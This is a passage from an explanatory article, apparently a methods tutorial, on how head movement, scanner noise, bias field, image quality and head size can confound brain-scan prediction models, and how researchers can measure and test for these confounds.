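# Checking whether image quality and head size explain a neuroimaging model's predictions

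## How scan quality and head size can pass for biology

Neuroimaging prediction models use a person's brain scan to predict a value such as their age, diagnosis or test score. Researchers train the models on people whose true value is known, then apply them to new people. Besides the brain, a scan records the size of the skull, traces of head movement, electronic noise and a bias field, which is a smooth variation in brightness caused by the scanner rather than the tissue. If any of these differ between patients and healthy people, a model can predict from them. Researchers usually attribute a model's success to the anatomy of ageing or the effects of an illness, but they can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model relied on these other differences.

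### What the scanner measures

According to *How Does an MRI Machine Work?* from NIST, the US standards agency, protons in the body respond to the magnetic fields and radio waves of a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine by releasing signals, which a computer can convert into images. A structural scan is a detailed three-dimensional image of anatomy, made up of small cubes called voxels. Structural scans are usually T1-weighted, which means the radio pulses are timed to make fatty white matter bright, watery fluid dark, and grey matter an intermediate shade.

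Software then sorts the voxels into tissue types and measures each type. Grey matter volume is the amount of tissue that contains nerve cell bodies, measured in the whole brain, in one region or at each voxel. Cortical thickness is the depth of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of grey matter, which is only a few millimetres thick. Both measurements depend on the software finding the edges of the grey matter, so a blurred image can distort them.

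Functional MRI (fMRI) trades image detail for speed. The scanner takes hundreds of images in a row to track changes in blood flow, which increases where the brain is active. Researchers use these images, often taken while the person rests without a task, to calculate functional connectivity, which is how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) uses a map of 64 regions, which gives 2,016 connectivity values per person, one for each pair of regions.

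### Training a model and scoring it

The model takes a set of brain measurements, X, or sometimes the raw image, and should predict a target, y. The prediction, ŷ, is its output for a person it was not trained on. The person must be new to the model because a flexible model can memorise its training data and score almost perfectly on it.

Most studies have no second dataset to test on, so they use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the sample into five equal parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. The accuracy is the average over the five rounds. A test person might be easier to predict if a sibling is in the training set, so *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* holds out one whole family at a time.

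Five measures of accuracy come up repeatedly. For a numerical target such as age, many studies give the correlation, r, between true and predicted values. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant error. The coefficient of determination, R², does not:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than predicting ȳ for everyone, and negative if they are worse than that. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values, in the target's units.

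Suppose three people are 40, 50 and 60 years old and a model predicts 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 20 years and R² is −5. Squaring the correlation would give an R² of 1, which is why the openness study warns against calculating R² that way under cross-validation.

R² also depends on the spread of ages in the test set. If a model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of six years, its R² is about 0.91 among people spread evenly from age 18 to 88, but about 0.52 among people spread evenly from 40 to 70. For this reason, Chyzhyk and colleagues prefer the MAE for comparing different test sets. Some of the checks for confounds rely on such comparisons, because they compare accuracy in one group of people with accuracy in another.

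For a yes-or-no target such as a diagnosis, the simplest measure is the percentage of people the model classifies correctly. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Correlation Is Not Prediction*, a review of MRI evidence in multiple sclerosis guidelines, points out that a model with a good AUC in the original data can still give systematically wrong risk estimates for new patients.

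### What a confound is

A confound, c, is a variable that is related to both the scan and the target but is not what the model is supposed to measure. Both relationships are necessary, because scanner noise that affects patients and healthy people equally makes a model less accurate but cannot help it tell them apart. Whether a variable counts as a confound also depends on the model's purpose. Restlessness, for example, may be part of the illness the model is meant to detect.

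Head movement is the standard example of scan quality passing for biology. On average, patient groups move more in the scanner than healthy comparison groups (Gilmore, Buser and Hanson, 2021, *Variations in structural MRI quality significantly impact commonly used measures*). *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix, 2026) cites evidence of this for autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and schizophrenia. A structural scan lasts around five minutes, and nobody keeps perfectly still for that long. Movement blurs the image, which makes the software underestimate grey matter. *Effectiveness of navigator-based prospective motion correction in MPRAGE data acquired at 3T* reports that measured cortex volume fell by an average of 15% when people moved and the scanner did not correct for it.

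Training a model to detect an illness from grey matter favours whatever separates patients from healthy volunteers, including blur. In a hypothetical sample of 100 patients and 100 healthy volunteers, 50 of the patients and 10 of the volunteers move during the scan, and the illness has no effect on the cortex. Ignoring natural differences in brain size, a model that labels anyone with a low cortex volume a patient will label exactly those who moved as patients. It classifies 50 patients and 90 volunteers correctly, which is 70% of the sample, compared with 50% for guessing. A paper could report this as detection of the illness from brain structure.

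Ordinary cross-validation doesn't protect against this, because the patients in the test set also moved more. Excluding visibly bad scans helps, but perhaps not enough. Bricout and colleagues describe earlier work that linked movement to grey matter measurements even in scans that had passed a manual check. Finding that the model relies on biologically plausible regions isn't reassuring either. *Brain age prediction using deep learning uncovers associated sequence variants* observes that movement lowers grey matter estimates much as ageing does. A model of brain age could therefore rely on blur and still appear to have detected shrinkage.

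Head size can confound a model's predictions even when the image is flawless. Men have larger skulls than women on average, and a larger skull usually holds more grey matter. A model meant to find sex differences in how the brain is organised can therefore classify many people correctly using head size, usually measured as total intracranial volume (TIV), the volume inside the skull. Such a model labels people with large heads male and people with small heads female, and makes most of its mistakes on people with mid-sized heads.

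Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, trained a sex classifier on grey matter volume without controlling for head size. It was 96.9% accurate on new people with the ordinary spread of head sizes, but 79.2% accurate on new people chosen so that the women and men had similar total intracranial volume (TIV). The classifier therefore relied heavily on head size, but not exclusively, since head size alone would have given little better than 50% accuracy in the matched group.

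The same problem can arise with traits other than sex. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* finds that people with larger heads tend to score higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that people who move their heads more tend to score lower. Head size and head movement could therefore both confound a model that predicts intelligence.

### Three separate questions

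"Is the model confounded?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Can the confounds predict the target?
- Do the model's predictions follow the confounds?
- Does the model predict anything beyond the confounds?

To find out whether the confounds can predict the target, the researcher builds a confound-only baseline, a simple model that gets only the movement score or the TIV, and checks how well it predicts. In the imaginary sample, the rule "anyone who moved is a patient" is right 70% of the time, so any model trained on that sample could have exploited movement. The baseline doesn't show whether a particular model did.

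A correlation between a model's predictions and a confound does not show that the model uses the confound. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) explains that if the target is related to the confound, even a model that does not use the confound will produce predictions that correlate with it. In the imaginary sample, a perfect model that identified every patient from real biology would have predictions that correlate at 0.44 with movement, because patients move more. The comparison therefore has to be among people with the same target value, for example by checking whether patients who moved get different predictions from patients who kept still. Spisak's partial confounder test does this. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions ŷ are independent of the confound c given the target y, written ŷ ⊥ c | y.

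The reverse comparison, among people with the same confound value, tests whether the model predicts anything beyond the confounds. If patients who kept still get the same predictions as volunteers who kept still, the model distinguishes the two groups only by movement. The full confounder test makes this comparison, with the null hypothesis ŷ ⊥ y | c. Spisak considers it the less useful of the two tests in practice. Rejecting this null shows only that the confound doesn't drive the model entirely, so a model that gets most of its accuracy from movement could still pass.

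Measuring how much accuracy remains after accounting for the confounds is often more informative. In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) divide a model's performance into a part that the confounds can explain and a part independent of them.

The table applies the three questions to three possible models of the same 200 people. The blur-driven model labels everyone who moved as a patient. The movement-blind model identifies every patient from biology. The mixed model labels everyone who moved as a patient, but it also uses some real biology, so it correctly identifies 30 of the 50 patients who kept still and mislabels 9 of the 90 volunteers who kept still.

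| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy from movement alone | Labelled as patients: patients who moved vs. patients who kept still | Labelled as patients, among people who kept still: patients vs. volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur-driven | 70% | 70% | 100% vs. 0% | 0% vs. 0% |
| Movement-blind | 100% | 70% | 100% vs. 100% | 100% vs. 0% |
| Mixed | 80.5% | 70% | 100% vs. 60% | 60% vs. 10% |

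Accuracy from movement alone is the same in every row because it doesn't involve a brain model. The mixed model is probably the most realistic of the three, and a single verdict of "confounded" or "not confounded" describes it worst, because its predictions vary with movement but also contain real information about the illness. A researcher might discard it after running only the partial confounder test, or publish it as a pure measure of disease after running only the full confounder test.

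### Who needs the answer

Confounds matter most when a researcher claims to have found a brain mechanism. That claim requires the model to predict something beyond the confounds, and if its predictions also follow the confounds, the regions it relies on may reflect blur or skull size. Wiersch and colleagues give an example. Researchers had found that sex classifiers made more mistakes on transgender people, and took this as a sign that transgender people's brains differ from those typical of their sex. But transgender people's total intracranial volume (TIV) may fall between that of cisgender women and cisgender men, in which case a classifier that relied on head size would make the same mistakes.

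A clinic thinking of buying a scan-based test needs to know instead whether the scan adds enough to be worth the money. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that MRI markers of brain ageing could be "nothing more than expensive measurements of head motion". If a cheap movement sensor or a tape measure predicts as well, the clinic should buy that. The predictions don't have to be free of movement, though. If the clinic's future patients will also move more than healthy people, movement is useful information, and Chyzhyk and colleagues argue that forcing the model to ignore it would be counterproductive.

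Predictions that follow the confounds are the biggest concern when a team moves a model to a new scanner, because the relationship between confound and target may not hold there. Chyzhyk and colleagues describe two imaging sites with different scanners, one of which recruited a much larger share of the patients. A model trained on the pooled data can learn to predict disease from differences between the scanners. At a third hospital, where everyone is scanned on the same machine, those differences can't help identify patients. Similarly, the blur-driven model in the table would identify no patients on a scanner that corrected completely for movement.

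## Measuring noise, bias field, image quality and head size

To test a model for confounds, a researcher first needs a measurement of each confound in each person. Few studies record these measurements during the scan, but free software can calculate most of them afterwards from the T1-weighted image. One such program, CAT12, measures brain structure and grades image quality in the same run. *Segmentation-based quality control of structural MRI using the CAT12 toolbox* (Dahnke, Kalc and colleagues, 2025) defines its measures of noise, bias field, voxel size, sharpness and surface errors.

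CAT12 converts each measure to a grade between 0.5 and 10.5, and a higher grade means a worse scan. It can also show the grade as a percentage, 105 − 10 × grade, so grade 2 is 85% and grade 3 is 75%. A higher percentage means a better scan, so mixing up the two scales reverses the sign of every correlation with quality.

### Noise

Noise is random speckle from the scanner's electronics and the body. Short scans and small voxels make it worse. The software sorts voxels into tissues by their brightness, so speckle causes it to assign some voxels to the wrong tissue.

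CAT12 measures speckle with the noise-to-contrast ratio (NCR):

NCR = min(σ_CSF, σ_WM) / c_min

CSF is cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid in and around the brain, and WM is white matter. Each σ is the average standard deviation of brightness within small blocks of that tissue, measuring five voxels on each side. The divisor, c_min, is the smallest difference in brightness between tissue types. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 units and the two most similar tissues differ by 80, the ratio is 0.05. If they differ by 40, the ratio is 0.10, and the same noise will cause more voxels to be assigned to the wrong tissue.

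Fluid and white matter are fairly uniform, so most of the variation within a block is noise. Dahnke and colleagues found that estimates from white matter shifted with age, because older people have more lesions there, and that estimates from fluid often failed in younger people. CAT12 therefore takes the lower of the two values. It does not measure noise in the air around the head, as many other programs do, because removing the face from a scan to protect the person's identity can alter that part of the image. When Raoul, Benedyk and colleagues (2025) removed the faces from 190 scans, CAT12's overall rating did not change significantly (*Analysis of Factors Affecting Quality in Structural Magnetic Resonance Images*).

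Head movement also raises the NCR, because it leaves ripples that look like speckle. A high value can therefore come from either the scanner or the person moving.

### Bias field

The scanner's receiver coils pick up more signal from nearby tissue, and radio waves spread unevenly through the head, especially in scanners with strong magnets. Both effects make some parts of the image brighter than others. CAT12 measures this with the inhomogeneity-to-contrast ratio (ICR):

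ICR = σ(smoothed white matter) / c_min

White matter should be about equally bright everywhere. Once smoothing has removed the speckle, most of the remaining variation comes from the bias field.

Most software corrects the bias field before measuring anything. For example, *Genetic patterning for child psychopathology is distinct from that for adults* applied *N4*, a standard correction algorithm, to scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American study of children. Because correction usually works, Dahnke and colleagues left the ICR out of CAT12's overall rating. Including it gave scanners with strong magnets worse ratings, even though their images were otherwise better.

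That is sensible for deciding which scans to keep, but it is not enough for checking a model, because a model trained on uncorrected images can use the bias field directly, and correction sometimes fails. The ICR also depends heavily on the scanner and its settings, so a model could use the bias field to identify where a scan came from. Researchers should therefore enter the ICR as a separate variable.

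### Voxel size and sharpness

The resolution score (RES) combines the lengths of a voxel's three sides, in millimetres:

RES = √((x² + y² + z²) / 3)

A 1 mm cubic voxel scores 1. A 1 × 1 × 3 mm voxel scores 1.91, more than its average side length of 1.67 mm, because squaring the side lengths gives the longest one extra weight. Each additional half millimetre adds one grade.

Small voxels don't guarantee a sharp image. Resampling a 2 mm image onto a 1 mm grid adds no detail, and movement blurs an image without changing its voxels. CAT12 therefore also calculates the edge-to-contrast ratio (ECR), which is how steeply brightness changes at the border between grey and white matter, divided by c_min. In simulated scans with a known resolution, the ECR correlated more strongly with resolution than the RES did (rank correlations of 0.585 and 0.332). But the ECR correlated more strongly still with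 noise, at 0.631, so a poor ECR grade doesn't prove that an image is blurred.

### Holes in the surface

To measure the cortex, software builds a closed surface around the white matter. The surface should have no holes through it, but noise and blur create them. The Euler characteristic counts them indirectly:

χ = V − E + F

V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces in the surface mesh. For a cube, χ = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and every other closed surface without holes also has a χ of 2. Each doughnut-like hole lowers χ by 2, so a surface with 50 of them has a χ of −98.

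FreeSurfer, a widely used program for measuring cortical thickness, reports this value as the Euler number. Some studies reverse its sign or report the number of holes instead. For example, Gilmore and colleagues give an average Euler number of 113, which must be one of these variants because the Euler number of a single closed surface can't exceed 2. Anyone combining datasets should check which version each one uses.

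A FreeSurfer Euler number is weaker evidence of image quality when the brain measurements also come from FreeSurfer. As Gilmore and colleagues point out, a failure in the program could change both the number of holes and the cortical thickness, even if the image was good. CAT12 calculates its own version, the full-brain Euler characteristic (FEC), from a coarser surface, but low-resolution scans and simplified tissue maps contain less detail, so they can have fewer holes and get a better grade.

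### Combining the grades

CAT12 combines four of the grades into a structural image quality rating (SIQR):

SIQR = ((NCR⁴ + RES⁴ + ECR⁴ + FEC⁴) / 4)^(1/4)

The symbols stand for the grades, not the raw measurements. For a scan with grades of 2, 2, 2 and 4, the fourth powers are 16, 16, 16 and 256. Their mean is 76, and the fourth root of 76 is 2.95, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean of the grades. The formula gives extra weight to the worst grade because small voxels can't make up for severe movement.

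Dahnke and colleagues tested the rating on simulated scans of a single brain with different amounts of noise, bias field and voxel size. Scans with worse ratings had less measured grey matter (rank correlation −0.647) and more measured white matter (0.805). Every scan had the same anatomy, so these differences were entirely measurement error.

The rating also depends on the scanner settings. Raoul and colleagues applied an earlier version to 2,779 scans and found an average grade of 1.84 for 1 mm voxels and 1.49 for 0.8 mm voxels. That difference of 0.35 is not far below the half grade that light movement adds. If a study scanned most of its patients at 1 mm and most of its volunteers at 0.8 mm, the ratings would differ between the groups even if nobody moved.

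To isolate movement, CAT12 can measure how far each scan's percentage score falls below the upper quartile of scores from the same protocol, meaning the same scanner settings. A drop of about 5 points usually indicates light movement, and 10 points strong movement. This adjustment removes the differences between protocols, so the analysis then needs a separate variable for protocol.

### Head movement

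Quality ratings measure the damage that movement does to an image. Functional MRI offers a more direct measure, because software can calculate how far the head moved between one image and the next. The usual summary is framewise displacement (FD), commonly calculated as:

FD = |Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz| + 50 × (|Δα| + |Δβ| + |Δγ|)

The first three terms are shifts in millimetres, and the last three are rotations in radians. Multiplying by 50 converts a rotation into the distance travelled by a point 50 mm from the centre of the head. A shift of 0.1 mm with a rotation of 0.002 radians gives an FD of 0.2 mm. Researchers usually average the FD over the whole functional scan.

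People who move a lot in one session tend to move a lot in the next, so some researchers also use FD to estimate movement during the structural scan. This estimate is only indirect, because someone may lie still for the structural scan and become restless later. Gilmore and colleagues prefer measures taken from the structural image itself, which are also available when a study has no functional scan.

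UK Biobank, a British health study, has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers. In *Confound modelling in UK Biobank brain imaging* (2021), Alfaro-Almagro, McCarthy and colleagues used manual ratings of movement in 871 structural scans to train a linear model that predicts these ratings from the Euler number, image smoothness and other metrics. They then applied the model to all the volunteers' structural scans. They also kept the movement measures from functional scans as separate variables.

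### Other software and human raters

MRIQC is the main alternative to CAT12. It calculates 68 metrics from each structural scan, many of which Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, list with their meanings. These are the most relevant to noise, blur and the bias field:

- The signal-to-noise ratio is higher in better scans.
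- The coefficient of joint variation compares the spread of brightness within grey and white matter with the gap between their averages. It rises with movement and with the bias field.
- The entropy focus criterion rises with the ghosting and blur that movement causes.
- The full width at half maximum is higher in blurrier images.
- The intensity non-uniformity metrics summarise the bias field, as estimated by N4.

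MRIQC and CAT12 overlap considerably. In the comparison by Dahnke and colleagues, MRIQC's signal-to-noise ratio for white matter had a rank correlation of 0.927 with CAT12's rating. Either program is probably enough for most studies. CAT12 is easier to interpret because its grades share a scale, whereas MRIQC gives more detail about particular faults.

How well the software agrees with human raters depends on the test. In a study by Gilmore and colleagues, trained raters passed or failed scans of 388 people aged 5 to 21, all taken on one scanner. CAT12's rating separated passes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. Bhalerao and colleagues compared the software's accept-or-reject decisions with those of human raters on 2,438 scans of mostly older people, taken on 39 scanner models. Agreement was only 0.28 for CAT12 and 0.30 for MRIQC on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and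 1 is perfect.

Part of the difference arises because kappa, unlike the AUC, depends on the software's cut-off for accepting a scan. A cut-off from one scanner may be wrong for another, and raters at different sites also apply different standards. Checking for confounds doesn't require a cut-off, so it is better to keep the full range of values than to reduce them to pass or fail.

In the study by Gilmore and colleagues, 37 of 158 FreeSurfer measurements correlated significantly with CAT12's rating even among the scans that passed, after correction for the number of tests.

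### Head size

Researchers commonly estimate total intracranial volume (TIV) in two ways. The segmentation method, which CAT12 uses, divides the contents of the skull into grey matter, white matter and fluid, then adds up the three volumes. Template scaling calculates how much a head must grow or shrink to match a standard head. If the standard volume is 1,800 ml and a head's volume must grow by a factor of 1.2 to match it, the estimated TIV is 1,500 ml.

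UK Biobank provides the scaling factor itself, which is higher for smaller heads. A researcher who mistakes it for a volume will conclude that women have larger heads than men.

Segmentation errors occur mainly at the outer edge. Fluid and bone are both dark on a T1-weighted scan, so the boundary between them can be hard for the software to detect. If the skull were a sphere with a volume of 1,500 ml, placing the edge 1 mm too far out all the way round would add about 4% to the measured volume.

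Template scaling depends on a good match between the head and the template. If the software matches the brain instead of the skull, someone whose brain has shrunk will appear to have a small head. This would be a serious problem in a dementia study, because the head-size variable would partly reflect the disease. Total brain volume has the same problem, so it isn't a good substitute for TIV. It is worth calculating TIV both ways where possible and inspecting the scans on which the two estimates differ most.

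Dahnke and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.089 between CAT12's image quality rating and total intracranial volume (TIV) in 554 adults. Image quality therefore can't be used as a measure of head size, and a model could be free of one confound and still depend on the other.

### Effects on brain measurements

The clearest evidence that scan quality biases large studies comes from ABCD. *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (2025) inspected 11,263 structural scans of children aged 9 and 10 and judged 55.1% of them suboptimal. Lower quality biased measurements of cortical thickness and surface area and produced both false-positive and false-negative associations with clinical measures.

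The Transmitter's *Poor image quality introduces systematic bias into large neuroimaging datasets* describes a comparison of cortical volume in children with and without reported aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour. The 4,600 best scans showed significant differences in three brain regions. Adding the next-best scans raised this to 21 regions, and using all the scans raised it to 43.

A larger sample can detect smaller differences, so some increase is expected. But more data shouldn't systematically make the differences themselves larger, and adding the next-best scans more than doubled them in some regions. In nine additional regions, the difference stayed about the same size, which suggests that those findings were real and needed the larger sample to be detected.

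Of the automated measures, the number of holes in the FreeSurfer surface best matched the manual ratings. Adjusting for the hole count reduced the bias but did not remove it, and worked less well than adjusting for the manual ratings. A model could therefore appear independent of the hole count while still relying on poor image quality that the count misses.

The choice of processing software also affects how much information about the confounds reaches the model. Delzant, Colliot and Couvy-Duchesne (2025), in *Choice of Processing Pipelines for T1-Weighted Brain MRI Impacts Association and Prediction*, processed 39,655 UK Biobank scans in several ways and estimated how much of the variation in each possible confound the grey matter measurements could jointly explain. These possible confounds included head movement, signal-to-noise ratio, head position in the scanner and body size.

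The answer was between 20% and 80%, after adjusting for age and sex. The median was 63–64% for grey matter volumes from FSL, another analysis package, compared with 32% for cortical thickness from FreeSurfer and 21% for cortical thickness from CAT12. The FSL measurements accounted for a median of only 5.8% of the variation in the lifestyle, health and other traits the researchers wanted to study, after adjusting for the confounds. A model trained on such data has much more information available about how the scan was taken than about most of these traits.

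These percentages don't mean that the confounds distorted the measurements by that much, because some confounds, such as body size, may have a real relationship with brain structure. CAT12's cortical thickness also accounted for the least variation in the traits, at 1.5%, so it isn't automatically the better choice.

### Which confounds matter for which target

*Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* trained models on the functional connectivity of 13,301 people from UK Biobank and 1,003 from another large dataset, and looked at which confounds affected the predictions. Besides the links between fluid intelligence, head size and movement, it found that the confounds differed between targets. Only movement clearly affected predictions of age. For neuroticism, a personality trait, the main confounds were age, scanner table position, imaging centre and scan date. A researcher who measured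 only movement and head size would have missed most of these.

The date of a scan can matter because scanners receive repairs and software updates, their performance drifts, and the kind of person a study recruits may change over the years. If a study scans most of its volunteers in the first year and most of its patients in the third, any drift in the scanner becomes a difference between the groups.

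Image quality can also differ between patients and healthy people, but the size of the difference varies. Raoul and colleagues compared 910 healthy people with 563 patients who had various psychiatric conditions or chronic pain. In the 1 mm scans, people with schizophrenia had significantly worse ratings than healthy people, but only by about 0.003 of a grade. Light movement worsens the rating by more than 150 times that amount. The 0.8 mm scans showed no significant difference between diagnoses.

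A gap of 0.003 is far too small to explain a successful classifier of schizophrenia. However, the team had already removed 27 visibly blurred scans, and an average can hide a minority of bad ones. Gilmore and colleagues also found no significant relationship between image quality and diagnosis in young people, although only 60 of their participants had no disorder. Patients often move more, but that alone doesn't show quality is a confound in a particular sample, so researchers need to compare the full distribution of ratings in their own groups.

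Age is a more consistent concern. Among the 5- to 21-year-olds studied by Gilmore and colleagues, older participants had better scans (r = 0.32). Among the adults studied by Raoul and colleagues, scan quality got worse with age in men but not in women. A model that predicts age could therefore use image quality in both groups, but in opposite directions.

### When a quality metric measures biology

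A quality metric is misleading if anatomy affects it. For example, if shrinkage of the cortex worsened a rating even in a perfect image, predictions of dementia would correlate with the rating, and a good model would appear to depend on image quality.

Dahnke and colleagues checked CAT12's rating for this. In simulated scans where the cortex thinned by up to 1 mm, far more than in normal ageing, the typical error in the rating was only 0.26 percentage points. In scans of 304 people with stroke lesions, masking the lesions made no significant difference to the rating. The rating didn't differ significantly between men and women either.

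The result for age is less clear. Age correlated with the rating at −0.187 in 554 adults, which the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.079). A simple correlation of that size in a sample that large would normally be highly significant, so it is safer to assume a small relationship with age than none. The relationship may be real, since older people may produce worse scans.

Simulated errors in the tissue map barely changed the NCR and ICR grades, but errors one voxel deep strongly affected the ECR and especially the FEC. If an illness makes the brain hard for software to segment, the ECR and FEC could get worse even though the image is fine. Repeating a check with the NCR alone is a simple way to see whether this affects the result.

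Other metrics are riskier because they may also reflect real differences in the brain. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues left out the entropy of the structural image, a measure of how disordered its brightness values are, because it could reflect real white matter lesions. They also warn that some estimates of movement from structural scans are strongly related to real differences in grey matter volume.

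### A practical minimum set

Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues built the most extensive list of imaging confounds, for UK Biobank. They started with 80 basic variables and created separate versions for each site, which gave 240. They then added 158 non-linear terms, 84 interactions between confounds and 120 variables for the date and time of the scan, for a total of 602. They compared this set with a conventional one of 29 variables based on age, sex, head size, site, movement and date.

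On average, the full set explained 11.1% of the variation in the brain measurements, and the conventional set explained 4.4%. The team tested about 28 million pairings of a brain measurement with another trait. Without adjustment, 1,665,274 were statistically significant, compared with 105,122 after adjusting for the conventional set and 53,995 after adjusting for the full set. Nobody knows how many of the lost associations were false, because adjustment can also remove real effects.

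Most studies are too small for 602 variables. For structural scans they probably don't need them, because head size, age and sex were by far the most important confounds, and both sets contain all three. The conventional set has no measure of noise or bias field, however, so a study that wants to check for those must add them. A reasonable minimum for a structural model is:

| Variable | What to use | What to watch for |
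|---|---|---|
| Head size | TIV in millilitres | Use the same method for everyone, and don't substitute brain volume |
| Noise | NCR | Movement raises it too |
| Bias field | ICR | CAT12's overall rating leaves it out |
| Overall quality | SIQR, adjusted for protocol | Check whether high means good or bad |
| Head movement | Average FD, or a manual rating if there is no functional scan | FD comes from a different part of the session |
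| Site | A category for each scanner, protocol and major software version | Some categories may contain only patients or only volunteers |
| Scan date | Days since the study's first scan, and that number squared | A repair or upgrade can cause a sudden jump |
| Age and sex | As recorded | Leave out whichever one is the target |

For models that use functional connectivity, FD matters more than the structural quality grades, and the position of the head or scanner table is worth adding if the scanner recorded it.

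All the values should come from the same software version, because the formula for CAT12's overall rating has changed. Researchers should also keep the values for scans they exclude. If more patients than volunteers fail the quality check, the patients who remain may be the ones with milder illness, who found it easier to lie still.

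## Deciding whether a variable is a nuisance or part of the biology

Suppose a team builds a model to diagnose ADHD from brain scans, then finds that its predictions correlate with head movement even among people with the same diagnosis. The model has failed if movement is a nuisance, but it may have detected a symptom if restlessness is part of ADHD. Testing can't settle which interpretation is right, so the team has to decide beforehand whether to treat movement as a nuisance or as part of the disorder.

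### Confounders, mediators and colliders

"Confounder" has a narrower meaning than "confound" and comes from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations. Researchers in that field draw their assumptions as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Through the lens of causal inference* (Chen, Cai and Taylor, 2024) illustrates the main types of variable using the sex, height and weight of 199 adults.

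A confounder is a cause of both variables under study. Sex, for example, affects both height and weight, so part of the link between them exists only because men tend to be taller and heavier. In the raw data, each extra centimetre of height goes with an extra 1.15 kg. Adjusting for sex, which amounts to comparing people of the same sex, lowers this to 0.81 kg, a better estimate of the effect of height itself.

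A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect, as height does between sex and weight. The men weighed 19.0 kg more than the women on average, and adjusting for height reduces the difference to 8.2 kg. Both figures are correct, but 8.2 kg is the difference between men and women of the same height, so it would be a mistake to report it as the whole difference.

A collider is an effect of both variables being studied, as in sex → weight ← height. The men were 13.3 cm taller than the women, but adjusting for weight wrongly cuts this difference to 7.0 cm, because men and women of the same weight tend to be short men and tall women. Adjusting for a collider can also create an association between two unrelated variables.

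The direction of the arrows has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the three arrangements can produce identical correlations and the statistical model that fits better isn't necessarily the correct one. In the height example, the model that wrongly adjusted for weight explained 67% of the variation, compared with 55% for the correct model.

A study can adjust for a collider unintentionally. Chen and colleagues count excluding people for head movement as adjustment. If illness and young age both make people fidget, the two can become related among those whose scans pass the quality check, even if they are unrelated in the population and however large the sample is.

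A causal diagram shows what adjusting for a variable would remove, but whether to remove it depends on what the researcher claims. In a diagnostic model, the illness usually affects the image. It may change the tissue, which changes the image, and it may also make the person move, which blurs the image. Movement is then a mediator between illness and image, but it is still a nuisance if the researcher claims to have detected changes in tissue.

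### Scanner noise

The bias field and noise from the scanner's electronics are almost always nuisances. No illness affects the electronics, and both variables become related to the target only through recruitment, so removing their influence should discard little biological information.

Measurements of noise are harder to classify because they also pick up movement, which is partly a trait of the person. The twin study *Genetic and environmental influences on MRI scan quantity and quality* estimates that genes account for about 45% of the variation in how many of a person's scans are good enough to keep. An overall quality rating can therefore contain information about the person, and the researcher should make separate decisions about the rating and about noise.

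### Head movement

Some symptoms are themselves movements, such as the tics of Tourette syndrome or the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Evidence from twins suggests that movement in the scanner shares genetic causes with the symptoms of ADHD. In *Head Motion and Inattention/Hyperactivity Share Common Genetic Influences*, Couvy-Duchesne, Ebejer and colleagues (2016) measured the head movement of 857 healthy young adults, mostly twins, during a five-minute functional scan and compared it with questionnaire ratings of inattention and hyperactivity.

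Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so comparing the two kinds of pair shows how much genes contribute. Genes explained about 40% of the variation in movement. People whose mothers rated them as more inattentive (r = 0.17) or hyperactive (r = 0.16) moved slightly more. The genetic influences on movement also correlated with the genetic influences on the mothers' ratings of inattention (0.24) and hyperactivity (0.23), while the non-genetic influences showed no significant correlation. When the participants rated themselves, the genetic correlations were not significant.

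Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues conclude that adjusting for movement would remove some of the signal that ADHD researchers are looking for. They estimate that movement shares about a quarter of the genetic factors behind ADHD, which looks too high. The shared proportion of variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.24 implies about 6%. The overlap could be larger in patients, however.

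Failing to correct for movement is also risky, because movement weakens the measured connectivity between distant brain regions. Several studies have reported weak connectivity in patients with ADHD between the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, two regions on the brain's midline. *Individual Differences in Impulsivity Predict Head Motion during Magnetic Resonance Imaging* suggests that this may be largely because the patients moved more.

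A person's tendency to move may be part of the illness, but the damage that movement does to the image is not, because blurring makes the brain measurements wrong whatever made the person move. Repairing the image is therefore safer than adjusting for each person's average movement. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues suggest censoring, which means deleting the individual functional images that movement spoiled. Alternatively, a researcher can split the variation in the brain measurements into a part linked only to movement, a part linked only to ADHD traits and a part linked to both.

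Censoring doesn't make a scan usable if the person moved throughout it, and excluding these people changes who is in the study. The people excluded may not be mainly those with the most severe symptoms. *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* reports that some Tourette patients with severe tics lie quite still in the scanner, while some with mild tics can't.

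### Head size

Total intracranial volume (TIV) is a real property of the person that reflects sex, genes and childhood growth. Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for it.

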